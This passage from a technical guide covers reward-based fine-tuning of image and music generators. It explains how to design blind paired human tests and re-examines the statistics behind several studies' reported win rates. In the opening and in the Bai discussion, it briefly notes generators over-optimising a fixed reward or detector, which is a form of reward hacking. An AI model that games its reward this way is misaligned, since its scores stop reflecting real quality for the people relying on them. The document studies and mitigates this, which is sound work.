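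None of these remedies corrects a reward that scores a faulty image as highly as a sound one. That requires an additional reward such as ArtifactReward, which needs a couple of hundred labelled images and a judge call for every training image. It covers only the faults described in its question, and if it is used as a fixed reward, the generator can over-optimise it too. Using the detector as a veto, or retraining it on the generator's latest outputs, reduces that risk. A team that adds a detector should still keep a separate set of labelled images, including some from late in the run, to check whether the detector still distinguishes good outputs from bad ones.

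## Testing the result with listeners and viewers

Preference models, automated judges and Fréchet distances can only predict how people will respond to an image or a piece of music, so people have to confirm that the outputs have improved.

### Running a paired test

In a paired test, each rater gets two outputs for the same prompt, one from the base model and one from the fine-tuned generator, and picks the better one without knowing which is which. The prompts should be new to the generator. Both outputs should start from the same random noise, because some noise leads to better outputs. Bai and colleagues did this by deriving the random seed from the prompt. The team should use the first output from each generator, because if it picked the best of several, the test would also measure how well it picks.

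Random order guards against raters who tend to pick the first or the second option. Clips should be equally loud because people often prefer the louder of two otherwise identical clips. Bai and colleagues set every clip to −23 LUFS, a loudness scale that allows for the ear's sensitivity to different frequencies. Images should have the same resolution and file format for a similar reason.

Raters should say which output they prefer overall and, separately, which fits the prompt better. Otherwise a generator could win with attractive outputs that don't match the prompt. A "no preference" option saves raters from guessing, but the team must decide beforehand whether to drop those answers or count each as half a win.

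The number of judgments depends on how small an improvement the team wants to detect. If people would choose the new generator with probability $p$, an 80% chance of a significant result at the usual 5% level takes about

$$n\approx\left(\frac{1.96\times0.5+0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p-0.5}\right)^2$$

independent judgments. That is 47 for a true win rate of 70%, 194 for 60% and about 780 for 55%.

Judgments by the same person are rarely independent. If each rater makes $m$ judgments and any two have a correlation of $\rho$, the team needs $1+(m-1)\rho$ times as many judgments as it would if they were independent. With 20 judgments per rater and a correlation of 0.05, the 194 judgments become about 380. Repeating prompts also increases the number needed, so judging 200 prompts once each is usually better than judging 20 prompts ten times each.

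### Four tests

| Test | Raters | Material | Questions | Win rate over the base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | 21 | 5-second music excerpts | Overall quality | 60.2% and 61.0% for two generators |
| Wang and colleagues | 7 | 30-second music clips | Overall preference | 69% |
| Mao and colleagues | 12 experts | Single images | Quality, aesthetics and match to the prompt | 72.4% on aesthetics with the DINO classifier |
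| Ban and colleagues | Arena's users | Single images | Overall preference | About 60% expected for FLUX.2-dev |

These percentages can't be used to rank the methods, because the base models differ and a win rate also depends on how carefully people judge and how easily they can notice the difference between outputs.

### Two listening tests

Bai and colleagues tested one generator trained on their aesthetics predictor and one trained to match Adobe's recordings through per-song FAD. Each rater compared 20 pairs of clips per generator, made from prompts drawn at random from Song Describer. To save time, the raters heard 5-second excerpts, cut from the same point in both clips.

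The first generator beat the base model on 85.2% of prompts by predicted aesthetics, and the second did so on 78.3%. Human voters preferred them to the base model 60.2% and 61.0% of the time, respectively. The group suggests that the first generator had overfitted to the predictor. That is plausible, but the two human results differ by only three votes out of 420, so there is no evidence here that the first generator's seven-point lead in predicted wins reflects better music.

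Over-optimisation may not explain the whole drop from 85% to 60%. The predictor always gives the same clip the same score, so it would record a 100% win rate even if every clip improved only very slightly. People are less consistent, and would choose the new clip about 60% of the time if every clip improved by 0.41 on the Bradley-Terry scale.

The group puts the lower limits for the two human win rates at about 56% and 57%, with 95% confidence. These limits assume independent votes, but the group acknowledges that votes from one rater may be alike. It reports almost the same limits from a second analysis that grouped the votes by rater. However, the total number of wins alone is enough to reproduce the second set of figures, so that analysis seems not to have accounted for differences between raters. The improvement is still convincing, because an interval around 60.2% would include 50% only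 if the 420 votes held no more information than about 90 independent ones.

Wang and colleagues' test, from October 2026, was much smaller. Seven listeners compared pairs of clips for 40 captions that didn't mention vocals. They could see the caption, and both clips in a pair were generated from the same seed. They chose the trained generator's clip in 36 of 52 judgments. The bootstrap 95% interval for the win rate runs from 48% to 89%, which includes 50%, so the evidence is weaker than it looks from the sign test (p = 0.008).

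The two calculations make different assumptions. The sign test gives a probability of about 8 in 1,000 that 52 fair coin flips would split at least as unevenly as 36 to 16. It treats every judgment as independent, but listeners made more than seven judgments each on average, and some captions came up more than once. If one listener loves heavy drums and the trained generator produces music with heavier drums, all of that listener's votes may reflect that one preference.

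The bootstrap allows for this by drawing seven listeners at random from the original seven, with repeats, and 40 captions in the same way. It then recalculates the win rate from those listeners' votes on those captions. One draw might include an enthusiastic listener three times and leave out a sceptic. After many draws, the middle 95% of the win rates form the interval.

If the votes were independent, the usual interval would be about 57% to 82%. The bootstrap interval may be too wide, because each draw weights a vote by the number of times its listener was drawn multiplied by the number of times its caption was drawn, and multiplying two random counts adds variation. With seven listeners and 40 captions, this makes the variance about 2.7 times as large even when the votes are independent, which would account for nearly all of the difference in width between the two intervals. The sign test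 probably overstates the evidence, and the bootstrap may understate it. Recruiting more listeners would help more than collecting extra votes from the same seven.

The reported number of judgments also seems too low. According to the paper, each listener rated between 10 and 40 pairs, so seven listeners should have produced at least 70 judgments. The count may leave out "no preference" answers. If so, listeners preferred the trained generator in at most 51% of all comparisons and the base model in at most 23%, with no preference in the rest. That would still favour training, but the difference would often have been too small to matter to the listener.

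### Three questions about each image

Mao and colleagues' experts chose the better image in each pair on quality (sound structure and no artefacts), aesthetics (appeal and composition) and alignment (match to the prompt). The main win rates for Adv-GRPO were:

| Reward used in Adv-GRPO | Compared with | Question | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | Flow-GRPO with PickScore | Quality | 70.0% |
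| PickScore | Stable Diffusion 3 | Aesthetics | 72.6% |
| Text recognition | Flow-GRPO with text recognition | Aesthetics | 85.3% |
| Text recognition | Stable Diffusion 3 | Alignment | 77.6% |
| DINO classifier | Flow-GRPO with DINO similarity | Quality | 66.3% |
| DINO classifier | Flow-GRPO with DINO similarity | Aesthetics | 75.2% |
| DINO classifier | Flow-GRPO with PickScore | Quality | 93.5% |
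| DINO classifier | Stable Diffusion 3 | Aesthetics | 72.4% |

Asking about aesthetics, quality and alignment separately revealed losses that one overall question could have hidden. The PickScore version beat the base model on aesthetics but lost to it on quality. The text-recognition version beat the base model on alignment but did slightly worse on aesthetics. Only the DINO version improved on the base model on all three.

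The most striking figure in the table, 93.5%, comes from the comparison against Flow-GRPO with PickScore, which had itself fallen below the base model on quality. A generator that training has damaged is easier to beat than the original, so the comparisons with Stable Diffusion 3 are better evidence of whether training was worthwhile.

The precision of these percentages is unclear because the paper gives two different sizes for the test. The main text gives 100 prompts for each reward setting and 12,000 judgments across ten comparisons, or 1,200 per comparison. The appendix gives 100 questions in total, each answered by three experts, which makes 300 judgments. If those 300 were split evenly across all ten comparisons, each would have only 30. For a win rate of 70%, the margin of error would be about 3 points with 1,200 independent votes and 16 points with 30.

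The experts also practised on reference examples until they agreed on the criteria, and the group resolved inconsistent answers during the test. Seeking agreement in this way makes sense for spotting an extra finger, but for aesthetics it can remove real differences in taste and make the preference look more widely shared than it is.

### From Arena points to a win rate

According to Arena's *FAQ*, the models stay anonymous until the user votes, and only these blind votes affect the rankings. Ban and colleagues' generators competed against the whole pool of models on the site, so their scores don't come from a direct comparison with the base model.

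Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, in *Chatbot Arena*, describe the site's scores as Bradley-Terry coefficients, the same kind of score that many preference models learn. The leaderboard stretches the scale so that a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. A lead of $\Delta$ points therefore gives an expected win rate of

$$P=\frac{1}{1+10^{-\Delta/400}} .$$

FLUX.2-dev scored 1,132.8 ± 14 before training, and the final averaged generator scored 1,202 ± 13. The 69-point difference corresponds to an expected win rate over the base model of $1/(1+10^{-69/400})$, or about 60%.

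The ± figures are probably 95% intervals, since the example in *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's published code for the leaderboard, calculates those. If the two errors are independent, the uncertainty in the difference is $\sqrt{14^2+13^2}\approx19$ points. The gain is then about 50 to 88 points, which corresponds to a win rate of 57% to 62%.

Ideogram 4's score rose from 1,204 ± 4 to 1,224 ± 13. A 20-point gain means an expected win rate of only 53%, although the model was already strong. Overlapping intervals can also leave a model's rank uncertain, and Arena now publishes each model's best and worst possible ranks alongside its score.

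The live votes are a useful check on the AI judges. The final FLUX.2-dev generator won 66.0% of comparisons judged by Gemini and 57.2% of those judged by GPT-5.4. Those win rates would correspond to leads of about 115 and 50 points, and its lead in the live votes falls between them. The votes don't show that averaging two generators helped, because the version before averaging scored 1,190, only 12 points below the final one, and that gap is smaller than the uncertainty in the final score.

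The preference model learned from Arena's users, so the result is good evidence that the method pleases those users on the prompts they choose to write. It is weaker evidence that the method would please illustrators or advertising agencies, who may want different things.

### What a single choice leaves out

At 120 beats per minute, a 5-second excerpt contains ten beats, or two and a half bars of ordinary pop. That is enough to hear a distorted cymbal but not to tell whether a melody returns or a build-up leads to anything. A 30-second clip holds 15 bars, still less than most songs need for a verse and a chorus. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that short clips limit how well their evaluation can assess long-range form, transitions and endings. A team that cares about these should play whole pieces, even if that means fewer comparisons, and ask listeners about development and endings separately.

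Originality is hard to judge in a pairwise comparison because a listener who doesn't recognise a borrowed melody may simply enjoy it. Wang and colleagues list originality among the qualities with no well-validated automatic measure. Searching the training data for close matches can catch direct copying, and musicians who know the style can point out clichés, but ordinary preference tests include neither.

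A pair of outputs also can't show that a generator keeps making the same thing, as happened in the longer *SMART* runs. Raters could instead compare two sets of eight outputs, each set made from the same prompt with eight different seeds, and choose the set they would rather work with. A second comparison could use sets that span several prompts.

An average win rate can also hide disagreement among raters. Suppose ten people each compare 20 pairs, and the new generator wins 60% overall. Everyone might slightly prefer it, or six people might choose it every time while four never do. In the second case, a company that replaced the old generator would disappoint four customers in ten. Reporting the win rate for each rater would show which case it is, provided each rater judges enough pairs. On a fixed budget, that requires recruiting fewer people, which makes the average less precise.
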